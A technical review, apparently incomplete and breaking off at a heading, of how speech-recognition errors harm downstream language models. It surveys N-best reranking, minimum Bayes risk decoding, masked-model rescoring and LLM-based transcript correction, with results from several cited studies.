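# N-best reranking and error correction for speech recognition that feeds language models

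## Recognition errors, N-best lists and how the damage is measured

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) turns recorded speech into text. In many voice assistants and telephone agents, an ASR system, or recogniser, writes a transcript, and a large language model then uses it to answer a question, search a document collection, write a summary or call a software tool. Engineers call this arrangement a cascade, and the language model is the downstream model. The downstream model receives only the transcript, not the audio. If the recogniser writes "fifty" where the speaker said "fifteen", the downstream model receives the wrong number, and nothing in the text marks it as doubtful.

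Recognisers make far fewer such mistakes than they used to. According to *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026), the best systems of 2005 had a word error rate (roughly, the percentage of words they get wrong) of 20–30%. The leaders on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, now reach about 4.4%, with around 2% on read speech and 5–12% on spontaneous speech. Even low error rates can make a language model that reads the transcripts less accurate. In *When Does an ASR Error Matter?*, Wang, Su and Xiong (2026) ran 594 spoken requests through three recognisers and had the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct turn each transcript into a tool call. The model produced the right action for 82.3% of the requests when given the true wording, 74.9% when given transcripts from the recogniser Whisper large-v3, whose word error rate was 6.3%, and 73.2% and 71.9% with the two weaker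 recognisers.

A repair step sits between the two stages. A survey by Peyghan, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), *Non-Intrusive Automatic Speech Recognition Refinement*, distinguishes it from fusion, which combines an outside language model's scores with the recogniser's own during decoding and so requires access to the decoder. Reranking, also called rescoring, takes the candidate transcripts the recogniser has produced, scores them again and picks one. Error correction generates a new transcript from one or more candidates. Neither method changes the recogniser, but both add a second pass and some delay. Correction can work from the final text alone, which is often all that a commercial service returns.

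### How a recogniser produces alternatives

Most current recognisers build a transcript from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the audio and the text so far. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token each time and never goes back, so an early error stays in the transcript. Beam search keeps several partial transcripts. It extends each one with the possible next tokens, adds each new token's log probability to the transcript's score, keeps only the best few (five, say), and repeats until the transcripts are complete. The final transcripts, ranked by score, are the recogniser's hypotheses and form the N-best list (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The top entry is the 1-best, the transcript that a plain cascade passes on. Beam search may still discard the correct transcript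 partway through because its opening words scored badly.

A longer list may add little variety. Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, points out that the top hypotheses may differ in only a few tokens when the recogniser is confident. Researchers therefore filter the list. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Dysarthric Speech Recognition*, used a beam of 50 on a collection of dysarthric speech (speech affected by poor muscle control) and kept the five highest-scoring distinct hypotheses. *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026) describes a similar method, which keeps the greedy transcript and four beam hypotheses that differ from it and from one another in more than case, punctuation and similar details.

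Even an N-best list of several hundred sentences holds only a small part of what the recogniser considered. A lattice, which holds much more, is a graph in which each link represents a word with a start time, an end time and a score, and each path from beginning to end is one hypothesis. Because paths share links, a lattice of modest size contains orders of magnitude more sentences than a practical N-best list. However, two paths may split the same second of sound into different numbers of words, so it is not obvious which words are alternatives to each other.

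Confusion networks line up the competing words in a lattice. Mangu, Brill and Stolcke's *Finding consensus in speech recognition* (2000) introduced a procedure for building them. It first merges links that carry the same word at overlapping times, then groups different words that compete for the same place, until the whole lattice forms a single row of positions. Each position lists its candidate words with their probabilities. A word's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all paths that run through it. Any leftover probability goes to a null word, which represents the possibility that no word was spoken there.

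In their example, a speaker said "I'm doing fine". The recogniser's top hypothesis, with a probability of 0.16, was "I do inside", which has every word wrong. Summing each word's probability by position across the ten best hypotheses gave the highest totals to "by" in the first position (0.45), "doing" in the second (0.49) and "fine" in the third (0.28). Choosing these words gives "by doing fine", which has one error instead of three.

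Lattices and beam scores are unavailable when a recogniser returns only text. *RECOVER* (Kumar and Sachdeva, 2026), a system for repairing names and technical terms, instead transcribes the same recording five times with Whisper large-v3, at temperatures of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At 0 the recogniser always picks its most probable token, and higher temperatures give less probable tokens a better chance. *Better Retrieval, Worse Robustness* (Bao, 2026) used the same five values and removed duplicates. The errors need to differ between transcripts, so that a drug name garbled in one is correct in another. Where a service offers no temperature setting, several recognisers can supply one transcript each. Kumar and Sachdeva also tried this on company earnings calls, with Whisper and four commercial systems.

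### Word error rate and the oracle gap

Word error rate (WER) compares a hypothesis with a reference, the transcript that a person has made of the same speech. An alignment program finds the smallest set of edits that turns one into the other and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N words in the reference,

WER = (S + D + I) / N.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a telephone utterance whose 13-word reference is "i um the phone is i left the portable phone upstairs last night". The recogniser produced "i got it to the fullest i love to portable form of stores last ...", which gets six of the reference words right. The alignment contains six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion, so WER is 10/13, or 76.9%. WER can exceed 100% because insertions count as errors but do not lengthen the reference. For a whole test set, researchers normally divide the total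 number of errors by the total number of reference words rather than averaging the WERs of individual utterances.

The error count depends on spelling conventions. Evaluators usually strip punctuation and standardise contractions and numbers first, but some differences always remain. Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) found in *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts* that, in medical dictation transcribed by Gemini 2.5 Flash, 77 of 182 "inserted" words were halves of compounds such as "post operative", which the reference wrote as one word. A corrector that joins them lowers WER without changing the meaning.

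Oracle WER is the WER that would result from always choosing the best hypothesis in each list. The oracle gap is the 1-best WER minus the oracle WER. Novosad reports a greedy-decoding WER of 6.02% for Zipformer-S, a small recogniser, on the harder development set of the audiobook corpus LibriSpeech. With 16 candidates per utterance the oracle WER was 4.44%, a gap of 1.58 percentage points, and with 128 candidates it was 3.53%, a gap of 2.49 points. The gap depends on the list as well as the recogniser, and changing one parameter of the sampling procedure removed about 90% of it. Lattices widen the gap further. On the telephone speech that Mangu and colleagues used, the 1-best WER was 38.5%, and the best path in each lattice would have given 9.5%.

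A working system cannot count on reaching the oracle WER, because finding the best hypothesis requires the reference transcript. The oracle is a lower bound on WER only for methods that choose a hypothesis and leave it unchanged. *HyPoradise* (2023), a benchmark that pairs N-best lists with true transcripts, adds a second bound, the "compositional" oracle, for methods that may recombine words from anywhere in the list. On one set of read newspaper sentences, the 1-best WER was 9.0%, the ordinary oracle WER was 6.5% and the compositional oracle WER was 5.3%. Neither bound applies to a corrector that supplies words from outside the list.

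Two invented lists, each with two hypotheses, show what these numbers leave out.

| | Report list | Dollar list |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker said | send the report to Anna | transfer fifteen dollars to Anna |
| 1-best | send the report two Anna | transfer fifty dollars to Anna |
| Second hypothesis | send the report to Anna | transfer fifteen dollars to Anna |

The two lists score the same on every measure so far. Each 1-best has one substitution in five words, a WER of 20%, and each list contains the true sentence, so its oracle WER is 0 and its oracle gap is 20 points. But the wrong candidate in the report list is ungrammatical, so anyone who knows English can reject it without hearing the recording. Both candidates in the dollar list are fluent, ordinary requests, so choosing between them requires the audio or some knowledge of what Anna is owed.

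### From word errors to downstream loss

The mistakes in the two lists also have different consequences. A capable downstream model will very probably send the report to Anna despite the "two", but it will also transfer fifty dollars, which is the wrong amount. If a corrector fixes only the first transcript, WER over the pair falls from 20% to 10% and the outcome does not change.

To see whether a repair helped, then, one has to score the downstream model itself under three conditions: on the true transcript, on the raw ASR text, and after the mitigation. The difference between the first two scores is the loss that recognition errors cause. The recovered share is the part of it that the mitigation wins back:

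recovered share = (score after mitigation − score on raw ASR text) / (score on the true transcript − score on raw ASR text).

If a model scores 80 on true transcripts, 70 on ASR text and 73 after mitigation, the recovered share is (73 − 70) / (80 − 70), or 30%. A negative value means the mitigation lowered the score. The share can exceed 100% because the score on true transcripts is not a strict upper limit. A recognition error or a correction can occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one.

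The recovered share becomes unstable when the loss is small. Bao synthesised questions in several English accents, transcribed them with Whisper large-v3, and had GPT-4o-mini answer them from retrieved documents. With the simplest retrieval method and a Nigerian accent, the loss in F1 (word overlap with the correct answer, scored from 0 to 1) was 0.104 on one question set and 0.043 on another. The same gain of 0.02 would be a recovered share of 19% on the first and 47% on the second, so the raw scores should be reported alongside the percentage.

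Much of the literature on repair reports only WER, which may not track how well the system using the transcript performs. Wang, Acero and Chelba (2003), in *Is Word Error Rate a Good Indicator for Spoken Language Understanding Accuracy*, found that better recognition did not always bring better understanding. *An approach to measuring the performance of Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) models* (2025) similarly found that, in applications built on language models, the recogniser with the lower WER did not always lead to fewer wrong answers.

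In results reported by Zheng and colleagues, one corrector raised WER but slightly improved language understanding. They took 1,567 dysarthric utterances whose 1-best, from a Whisper large-v2 model adapted to such speech, contained at least one error. A corrector based on Llama-2-7B and trained on ordinary speech raised WER from 21.98% to 24.25%. Yet when two small classifiers read the corrected text, accuracy in identifying the speaker's intent rose from 82.51% to 83.34%, and the F1 score for extracting details such as dates and names rose from 52.15 to 53.45. These gains are modest, and the "correct" labels were the classifiers' own outputs on the true transcripts. The better correctors also ranked differently on the two measures. Qwen2-7B had the lowest WER, 18.79%, but Llama-3.1-8B, at 18.89%, had the higher F1 score for details, 59.81 compared with 57.85.

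Part of the trouble is that WER gives every word the same weight and ignores how errors cluster. For a dictation of eleven sentences, as *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) notes, a WER of 9% can mean one wrong word in every eleven or one whole sentence missing from an otherwise perfect text. With a corrector there is a further problem, because its WER is a net figure. Kudryavtsev and colleagues split the improvement exactly:

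fall in WER = (words repaired − words damaged + insertions removed) / N,

where "insertions removed" is itself net of any that the corrector adds. A system that repairs thirty articles and damages ten amounts of money shows a healthy fall. They therefore also report a fix-rate, the share of faulty transcripts in which the number of errors drops, and a break-rate, the share of error-free transcripts that acquire an error.

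There is also good evidence that WER tracks downstream loss. Across Bao's accents, question sets and retrieval methods, WER and the loss in F1 correlated at 0.88. In the Persian benchmark *PARSA-Bench* (2026), models with lower WER consistently did better at translation, reading comprehension and other tasks that depend on the words spoken. I think the conflicting findings are compatible because the comparisons vary different things, though this is my inference and neither study tested it. Changing the accent or the recogniser mostly changes the number of errors. A corrector also changes the mix of errors, because the ones easiest to fix from text alone are those that grammar exposes, and a strong downstream model could often have understood the text despite them. WER therefore predicts fairly well where the loss will be large, but it is a poor measure of how much of that loss a corrector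 has removed.

There are four views on how to remove the damage from recognition errors. Supporters of reranking argue that the right words are often already in the list, and that choosing an existing hypothesis avoids the risk of inventing text. Supporters of error correction argue that the list often lacks those words, and that a language model free to write new ones can restore them. Others would pass the N-best list or confusion network to the downstream model, which can use the task and the conversation to choose between hypotheses. Those who favour giving the downstream model the audio argue that any transcript, even a corrected one, lacks the evidence that separates "fifteen" from "fifty".

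## The case for choosing among the hypotheses

The main advantage of reranking is that the downstream model always receives a sentence the recogniser derived from the audio. A reranker cannot finish an interrupted sentence or replace an unfamiliar surname with a famous one unless the recogniser had already listed that wording. It can still replace a correct 1-best with a worse hypothesis, but the result is never worse than the worst entry in the list. Most rerankers also put a weight on the new evidence, which engineers can lower to reduce its influence. At a weight of zero, the reranker returns the original 1-best.

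Around 1990, researchers began to have recognisers output an N-best list of sentences, so that a slower and better model could check a few candidates instead of searching every possible word sequence. In 1997 Jonathan Fiscus introduced ROVER, which aligns the transcripts of several recognisers and takes a vote at each word position. ROVER is reranking only in a loose sense, because the winning words may come from different systems and form a sentence that none of them produced. Early rescoring relied on n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it. Novosad traces neural rescoring to 2010, when Mikolov and colleagues showed that recurrent neural networks rescored N-best lists much better than n-grams did. By 2019 researchers were also rescoring with masked language models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it.

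### Adding a language model's score

The standard method adds two scores for each hypothesis h:

score(h) = log P(ASR) + λ log P(LM).

P(ASR) is the probability that the recogniser gives to h given the audio. P(LM) is the probability that a language model gives to the text of h, without the audio. The weight λ sets how much the text score counts, and researchers usually choose the value that gives the lowest WER on a development set. Some papers, such as *Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring with Pre-trained Language Models* (2023), put the weight on the recogniser's term instead, which produces the same ranking once the weight is rescaled.

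The table applies the formula to the report list and the dollar list from the previous section, with illustrative scores and λ = 0.5. Log probabilities are negative, so the best hypothesis is the one with the score closest to zero.

| Hypothesis | log P(ASR) | log P(LM) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| send the report two Anna (wrong) | −4.0 | −30 | −19.0 |
| send the report to Anna (right) | −4.6 | −22 | −15.6 |
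| transfer fifty dollars to Anna (wrong) | −4.0 | −20.0 | −14.0 |
| transfer fifteen dollars to Anna (right) | −4.1 | −20.3 | −14.25 |

In the report list, the recogniser gives "two Anna" about 1.8 times the probability of "to Anna". The language model gives "to Anna" about 3,000 times the probability of "two Anna", so any λ above 0.075 reverses the order. In the dollar list, both models score the wrong sentence slightly better, so no positive λ can put the right one first. The language model scores "fifty" slightly better only because of how often such sentences occur in ordinary text, which has no bearing on what this speaker said.

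Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Masked Language Model Scoring* that adding the language model's score during beam search requires the speech recognizer and the language model to split text into the same tokens and work from left to right. A second pass has neither restriction, so it can use any model that can score a finished sentence.

That freedom matters for masked language models, which do not directly give the probability of a sentence. Salazar and colleagues use the pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) instead. The program hides one token of the hypothesis, records the log probability that the model gives to the hidden token, restores it and moves to the next. The PLL is the sum:

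PLL(h) = Σ log P(token t | all the other tokens of h).

The name "San Francisco" shows how pseudo-log-likelihood (PLL) differs from an ordinary left-to-right score. GPT-2, which reads from left to right, gives "San" a log probability of −7.749 because few sentences begin with it, and "Francisco" −0.944, for a total of −8.693. RoBERTa, a masked model, predicts each word from the other, and its total is −1.006. Left-to-right scoring therefore gives low values to rare names even when they are fluent, while PLL mostly measures whether the words fit together.

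Salazar and colleagues tested both kinds of score on 100 hypotheses per utterance from an end-to-end recogniser that was already less accurate than the best systems of its time. The figures are WERs on LibriSpeech's two test sets.

| | Easier set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| 1-best | 7.26% | 20.37% |
| GPT-2 (345 million parameters) | 5.30% | 17.26% |
| RoBERTa large | 5.05% | 16.79% |
| BERT base, further trained on LibriSpeech's book text | 4.58% | 15.96% |
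| Oracle | 2.81% | 12.85% |

RoBERTa closed about half of the oracle gap on each set, and the BERT model with extra training on suitable text closed about 60%. These are among the best results for reranking, and they were obtained with a weak recogniser and a long N-best list.

The scores can lead to a worse choice of hypothesis. In one utterance, the speaker read "clapping truth into jail gagging the mouth of the student", and the 1-best hypothesis began "clasping truth and jail ya in the mouth". Reranking with GPT-2 selected a hypothesis that began "class in truth", which uses more common words but sounds less like the speech. The adapted BERT recovered "gagging" but kept "clasping", which is wrong but close to "clapping".

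PLL is slow because the model must process a separate copy of the sentence for every token. A list of 100 hypotheses of 20 tokens each needs 2,000 passes. *RescoreBERT* (2022) and Salazar and colleagues both train a model to estimate a sentence's PLL in one pass. In Salazar and colleagues' experiment, this raised WER on the harder development set only slightly, from 15.17% to 15.53%, compared with 19.79% for the 1-best.

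### Choosing the candidate closest to the others

Picking the highest score amounts to picking the hypothesis most likely to be entirely right. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks instead for the hypothesis with the lowest expected number of errors. It treats each candidate in turn as the possible truth, counts how many errors the hypothesis would then contain, and weights the count by how probable that truth is:

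expected errors of h = Σ P(h′) × d(h, h′).

Here P(h′) is the posterior probability of candidate h′ given the audio, and d is the number of word edits between the two sentences.

| Hypothesis | Posterior | Expected word errors |
|---|---|---|
| took the yearly training today | 0.40 | 0.35 × 3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.80 |
| book the early train today | 0.35 | 0.40 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.45 |
| book the early trains today | 0.25 | 0.40 × 3 + 0.35 × 1 = 1.55 |

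"Took the yearly training today" is the most probable single sentence, but it differs from each of the others by three words. The two "book" sentences differ from each other by one word and together hold 60% of the probability. MBR therefore chooses "book the early train today".

Goel and Byrne applied this principle to speech recognition in 2000, and recent work has applied it to neural recognisers. In *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, Jinnai (2025) draws hypotheses at random from Whisper's own distribution. Probable sentences turn up more often, so each sample can count equally. Jinnai compares the samples using BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences from machine translation, instead of edit distance. With a word-edit measure, the method becomes a form of ROVER-style voting. On LibriSpeech's easier test set, Whisper large-v3 had a WER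 of 3.6% with greedy decoding, 3.1% when MBR chose among four samples and 2.9% with 64. Wider beams did not help. The method needs no training or second model.

With four or eight samples, MBR did worse than greedy decoding on two recognisers outside the Whisper family, S2T-small and SeamlessM4T. On noisy recordings of meetings, it raised Whisper large-v3's WER from 38.0% to 56.8%. Jinnai found that the extra errors were concentrated in utterances of fewer than six words, such as "yeah". Two short sentences often share no word sequence, and BLEU then gives no basis for choosing between them. Many voice commands are that short, so a voice assistant would need a different measure. The amount of computation also grows quickly, since N samples require N transcriptions and about N² comparisons. Jinnai suggests doubling the number of samples until the choice stops changing.

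Jinnai also found that MBR, which relies on agreement among Whisper's own samples, made fewer errors than two rerankers that use language models to score fluency. The test used 1,000 LibriSpeech utterances with 64 samples each. WER was 4.2% for greedy decoding, 3.3% for MBR and 1.3% for the oracle. NoRefER, a language model trained to rank transcripts, had a WER of 7.3%. The scoring method of *ProGRes* (2024), which adds a large language model's score to the recogniser's, had a WER of 4.3%. That comparison is somewhat unfair to *ProGRes*, because its best published results used GPT-4 and Jinnai had to substitute Llama-3.

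MBR finds the centre of the recogniser's distribution, so it cannot correct an error that most of the samples share. If "fifty" appears in 40 of 64 samples and the rest of the sentence is the same in all 64, MBR returns "fifty" even if that word is wrong.

### How much of the gap a text score closes

Novosad's study of recognisers that use connectionist temporal classification (CTC) gives the most detailed account of the limits of reranking. A CTC recogniser assigns probabilities to tokens, and to a "blank", for each short slice of audio. It then merges repeated tokens and deletes the blanks. Each slice's output depends on the whole recording but not on the text chosen so far, so little in the recogniser's design favours well-formed sentences.

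Novosad first tested whether such a recogniser already contains the information needed to pick a better hypothesis. Using Zipformer-S, which has 22 million parameters, and 16 candidates for each of 2,864 LibriSpeech utterances, Novosad compared eleven scoring methods with greedy decoding. They included the recogniser's own probability for each sentence, versions adjusted for length, MBR with the recogniser's posteriors, a small network trained on 14 features of the candidates, and another that took the recogniser's internal representation of the audio as input. None produced a statistically significant improvement. The best lowered WER from 6.02% to 5.99% (p = 0.16). One method, which averages over random disturbances of the network, at first seemed to close 10% of the oracle gap, but when Novosad repeated it with five random seeds, none gave a significant gain.

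MBR failed because the recogniser was too confident. If "took the yearly training today" in the train example had a posterior of 0.98 instead of 0.40, the other candidates would carry almost no weight, and MBR would return the same sentence as greedy decoding. Jinnai had the same problem with wav2vec 2.0, another CTC recogniser, whose random samples were all identical to the greedy transcript. Whisper's samples vary usefully. A plausible reason for its better results is that its decoder predicts each token from the text so far and is in effect already a language model, although neither study tested this.

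Adding the PLL from an outside language model, RoBERTa, to the recogniser's score lowered WER from 6.02% to 5.92% with 16 candidates, and only to 5.89% with 128. Novosad then used the PLL scores to set the posteriors for MBR, flattening them so that no single candidate dominated, and measured the distance between candidates in characters. This gave 5.79% with 16 candidates and 5.53% with 128. Without the flattening, WER with 16 candidates rose to 7.93%.

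On a test set not used to make these choices, MBR with RoBERTa and 128 candidates lowered WER from 5.96% to 5.42%. The oracle WER was 3.37%, so the method closed 20.7% of the gap and left 2.05 points. In the development set, 964 utterances had a candidate better than the greedy transcript. The method chose the best candidate for only 137 of them, but its choice was within one word of the best for 83%. That may be close enough for a downstream model, unless the word that differs is important, such as an amount of money.

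Novosad's evidence shows that this recogniser's own scores can't improve the choice any further and that adding a text score helps. It does not show that better language modelling would close the remaining four-fifths of the gap, so it supports a narrower claim than Novosad's conclusion that the bottleneck is linguistic, not acoustic. A search over 63 variants of the method gained only another 0.07 points, and adding GPT-2 to RoBERTa gave no significant improvement. Choosing by RoBERTa's score alone raised WER to 9.75%. Many of the remaining choices may be like "fifty" and "fifteen", where the text gives no further help. Novosad's proposals include a reranker that uses the audio as well as the text.

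The same settings gave significant gains in 11 of 13 conditions, including with a larger recogniser and on recorded TED talks, where WER fell from 11.30% to 10.57%. One exception was VoxPopuli, a corpus of European Parliament speeches, where WER went from 18.29% to 18.33%. For 91.5% of its utterances, even a list of 128 candidates contained none better than the greedy transcript, and the oracle gap was only 0.31 points. The other exception was speech mixed with equally loud noise. The lists there did contain better candidates, with an oracle WER of 15.57% against 17.88% for greedy decoding, but choosing among them lowered WER only to 17.64%, a change that was not statistically significant. Novosad attributes this to the poor quality of the candidates overall.

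Reranking can still help under either condition. Jinnai also mixed in noise as loud as the speech, and MBR over 64 samples from Whisper large-v3 lowered WER from 11.7% to 9.8% on VoxPopuli and from 8.1% to 5.7% on LibriSpeech. The recogniser that produces the list seems to matter more than how difficult the recording is.

### Storing a large language model's scores in advance

A large language model might judge text better than RoBERTa, but running one over every hypothesis of every utterance is slow and expensive. Li, Shinozaki and Kawahara (2026), in *Cached LLM Probability Retrieval for Speech Recognition*, do most of that work beforehand. They run Qwen2.5-0.5B or Qwen3-8B over text that resembles what users will say and store the log probability of each token after a given context. During recognition, the system looks up each token of each hypothesis. If it finds no entry, it tries a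 shorter context, and if every context fails, it uses a neutral score. It then sums the token scores for each hypothesis and combines that sum with the recogniser's score in a weighted total.

This version needs no training and makes no calls to the language model during recognition. A variant calls the model for missing entries, but only when the top two hypotheses have nearly equal scores. The stored contexts can be short. In 67 of 78 comparisons, eight tokens did as well as any longer context, and using more than 32 tokens never helped.

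The cached scores improved on the recogniser's first transcript in 28 of 39 combinations of recogniser and dataset. That count uses the best of four variants for each combination (two language models, each with and without live calls), so a single variant chosen in advance would probably do worse. The gains depended heavily on the recogniser. Whisper-small improved on all nine datasets, by an average of 8.13 percentage points. Whisper large-v3 improved by no more than 0.16 points on any dataset, and the variants without live calls made its average slightly worse.

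Li and colleagues name three conditions for success. The list must contain a better hypothesis, the recogniser must not already have ranked it first, and the cache must cover enough of the text to change the ranking. The first two explain the difference between the Whisper models well, but the third is harder to reconcile with the results. For Whisper-small on Mandarin, the character error rate fell from 34.0% to 24.8%, although the cache supplied a score for only about 2.5% of tokens, which is probably too few to account for the fall. Some of the gain may come from giving every missing token the same fixed score, which can shift the choice towards shorter or longer hypotheses. The paper reports no experiment that separates this effect from that of the language model's knowledge of the language.

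### Which errors rescoring repairs

The examples so far suggest that a text score mainly repairs errors that look wrong on the page. In *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues (2022) tested this by comparing one recogniser's output on about ten hours of French radio and television before and after rescoring with a four-word n-gram model and a recurrent neural network. WER fell from 15.45% to 13.24%, a relative reduction of 14.3%. Errors in detailed grammatical categories, such as a feminine plural noun, fell by the same proportion. SemDist and BERTScore, which measure how far the transcript's meaning is from the reference, improved by only 9.0% and 8.1%.

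These percentages are not strictly comparable, since a distance between meanings and a count of wrong words have different scales. Some measures of form also improved only modestly, with character errors falling by 10.2%. The study's breakdown by type of word is more informative. It measured the average distance in meaning between the reference word and the transcribed word for each type. Rescoring reduced this distance by about a third for adjectives and verbs, but by only 13% for proper names and 11% for numbers.

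This is what we would expect from the dollar list. A verb in the wrong form lowers the language model's score because it doesn't fit the words around it, but swapping one plausible number for another leaves the sentence just as fluent. Rescoring also did harm on informal speech. The utterances that ended up with more errors had 1.23 times as many hesitations, cut-off words and similar features. The Kaldi recogniser and the n-gram and recurrent models belong to an older generation, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems. The reason that numbers gain least still applies, because a stronger language model would also score "fifty dollars" and "fifteen dollars" about equally.

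None of these studies ran a downstream model on the selected transcripts, so their WER results do not show how much downstream loss reranking removes.

### The limits of the list

A reranker cannot recover the right words if an utterance's list lacks them. Longer lists help, but the gains shrink as the list grows. In Novosad's experiments, going from four candidates to eight lowered the oracle WER by 0.40 points, and going from 64 to 128 lowered it by 0.18. The better hypothesis is also harder to find in a longer list, which is why simple score addition stopped improving after eight candidates.

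Forcing the candidates to differ more does not solve the problem. The sampling change that removed most of Novosad's oracle gap raised the average difference between two candidates from 2.65 edits to 8.24. But most of the new variation was in words that the recogniser had already got right, and the oracle WER rose from 4.44% to 5.86%.

Wu and Chen (2025), in *LLM-Driven Hypothesis Set Refinement for Enhanced ASR Post-Processing*, had a similar result when they picked the ten most varied hypotheses from a list of 30. On AISHELL-1, a corpus of read Mandarin, even the best of those ten had an average error rate of 8.89%, against 8.33% for the recogniser's 1-best. Asking GPT-4o to pick the ten worked better. The oracle error rate was 4.43%, compared with 4.74% for the recogniser's own top ten, and the best reranker's error rate fell from 5.89% to 5.63%. On LibriSpeech's harder test set, the best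 reranker's error rate fell from 9.82% to 9.56%. These gains are small for the price of calling GPT-4o on every utterance. A reranker that reads all 30 hypotheses might have done as well without the call, but Wu and Chen give no figures for one. When GPT-4o had to choose the final sentence itself, it did worse than nearly all the dedicated rerankers, though it did much better when free to rewrite.

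Other systems relax the rule that the output must come from the recogniser's list. Kang, Van Gysel and Siu (2024), in *Transformer-based Model for ASR N-Best Rescoring and Rewriting*, found that a model that could both rewrite and rescore outperformed one that could only rescore. *ProGRes* still selects from a list, but adds hypotheses written by a language model. It gives each of them the ASR score of the recogniser's best hypothesis, so it can choose one without checking the added words against the audio. Both systems can output words that the recogniser never proposed, but they lose the guarantee against invented words.

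## The case for rewriting the transcript

A corrector can take one correct word from the first hypothesis and another from the third, and it can supply a word that no hypothesis in the list contains. Its WER can therefore be lower than the list's oracle WER, which is the lowest any reranker can reach.

Suppose a patient asks a pharmacy's voice agent to "refill the metformin before my flight on Thursday" (metformin is a common diabetes drug). The recogniser returns three hypotheses.

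| Hypothesis | Errors | WER |
|---|---|---|
| refill the metforming before my fight on Thursday | 2 | 25% |
| we fill the metformed before my flight on Thursday | 3 | 37.5% |
| refill a metaphor before my flight and Thursday | 3 | 37.5% |

The 1-best is already the best sentence in this list, so even a perfect reranker would leave WER at 25%. A word-by-word vote in the style of ROVER could take "flight" from the other two hypotheses, leaving one error and a WER of 12.5%, but it couldn't produce "metformin", which isn't in any hypothesis. A language model can use what people refill at a pharmacy and how the drug's name sounds to supply the word and bring WER to zero.

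In a real example from *HyPoradise*, a recogniser transcribed the name of a Chinese oil company as "xinnepec" in its first hypothesis and "xinepec" in its second. Given the list of hypotheses, GPT-3.5 wrote "Sinopec", and took "petrochemical" from the second hypothesis where the first had "petro chemical". *HyPoradise* also reports that on LibriSpeech the second hypothesis had fewer errors than the first in 14% of cases, but where the first had a wrong token, the second had the right one 34% of the time. The two percentages have different bases, since many first hypotheses have no error to improve on. Even so, a reranker that keeps the first sentence discards many correct words.

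### Learning from pairs of faulty and true text

Early neural correctors treated correction as translation from faulty text into correct text. They used sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder reads the whole input and a decoder then writes the output token by token. Dutta, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Error Correction in ASR using Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, started from BART, a model already trained to restore sentences with masked and shuffled words. Without further training, BART did not reduce errors, and WER on American speakers went from 22.40% to 22.43%.

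They then trained BART on pairs of faulty and correct sentences, and WER depended on the source of the errors. When a program made the errors by swapping words for homophones, WER fell to 21.72%. Errors from a different recogniser, wav2vec2, brought it to 20.62%, and errors from a half-trained version of the recogniser whose output BART was correcting brought it to 19.82%. Giving BART the pronunciation of each hypothesis as well as its spelling gave a WER of 19.78%.

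The trained model turned "is it text it optible" into "is it tax deductible", and repairs like this make correction attractive. WER fell, but the character error rate rose from 8.9% to 12.28%. Dutta and colleagues attribute the rise to the recogniser's training, which keeps its output close to the sounds. A recogniser that gets "restaurant" wrong may write "restauran", which any reader can understand, whereas a corrector's mistakes tend to be different real words. Such substitutions could cause more trouble for a downstream model, even at a lower WER.

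### One hypothesis or several

Giving a corrector several hypotheses instead of only the 1-best helps it locate errors, because errors are likely where the hypotheses disagree. In *N-best T5*, Ma, Gales and colleagues (2023) joined the hypotheses end to end, best first, with a marker between them, and trained the sequence-to-sequence model T5 to output the correct sentence. The recogniser transcribed its own training recordings almost perfectly, so they had to create errors for T5 to train on. They blanked out stretches of time and bands of frequency in the audio, transcribed it again, and dropped any output with a WER above 25%, which left 262,000 training pairs.

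In a follow-up paper, *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024), Ma, Qian and colleagues measured how much the extra hypotheses help. They used two recognisers, Whisper small.en and a Conformer-Transducer trained on LibriSpeech. They trained a separate T5 for each combination of recogniser and list length, but gave GPT-3.5 only instructions. The figures are WERs on LibriSpeech's harder test set.

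| Corrector's input | T5 on Transducer | T5 on Whisper small.en | GPT-3.5 on Transducer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.90% | 7.37% | 6.90% |
| 1-best | 7.00% | 7.03% | 8.25% |
| 3-best | not tested | not tested | 7.01% |
| 5-best | 6.49% | 6.59% | 6.64% |
| 10-best | 6.37% | 6.39% | 6.69% |

With a single hypothesis, GPT-3.5 raised the error rate by more than a point. With five, it lowered the rate, and using ten made little further difference. On TED talks, which this Transducer transcribed badly, GPT-3.5 helped even with only the 1-best hypothesis, lowering WER from 13.53% to 11.95%. Five hypotheses brought it down to 11.35%.

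The list has to contain meaningfully different transcripts, and Whisper's often did not. After stripping punctuation and capitals, Ma and colleagues found about three distinct sentences among Whisper's top five, compared with nearly five for the Transducer. Many of the remaining differences were words dropped or added. GPT-4, again with instructions only, cut WER by an average of 25.2% across three test sets for the Transducer and by 2.6% for Whisper small.en. The benefit also shrank as the recogniser grew, with relative reductions on LibriSpeech's harder set of 17.6% for Whisper base.en, 7.5% for medium.en and 1.4% for large-v2. A general-purpose prompt is therefore likely to improve a strong recogniser's output much less than the headline results suggest.

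Mixing recognisers restores some of the variety. GPT-4 reached a WER of 4.72% when given two hypotheses from Whisper small.en and three from the Transducer, compared with 5.79% for five from the Transducer alone and 6.67% for five from Whisper alone. A ROVER vote over the mixed list gave 5.95%, so most of the improvement over the vote came from the language model.

### Prompting and fine-tuning large language models

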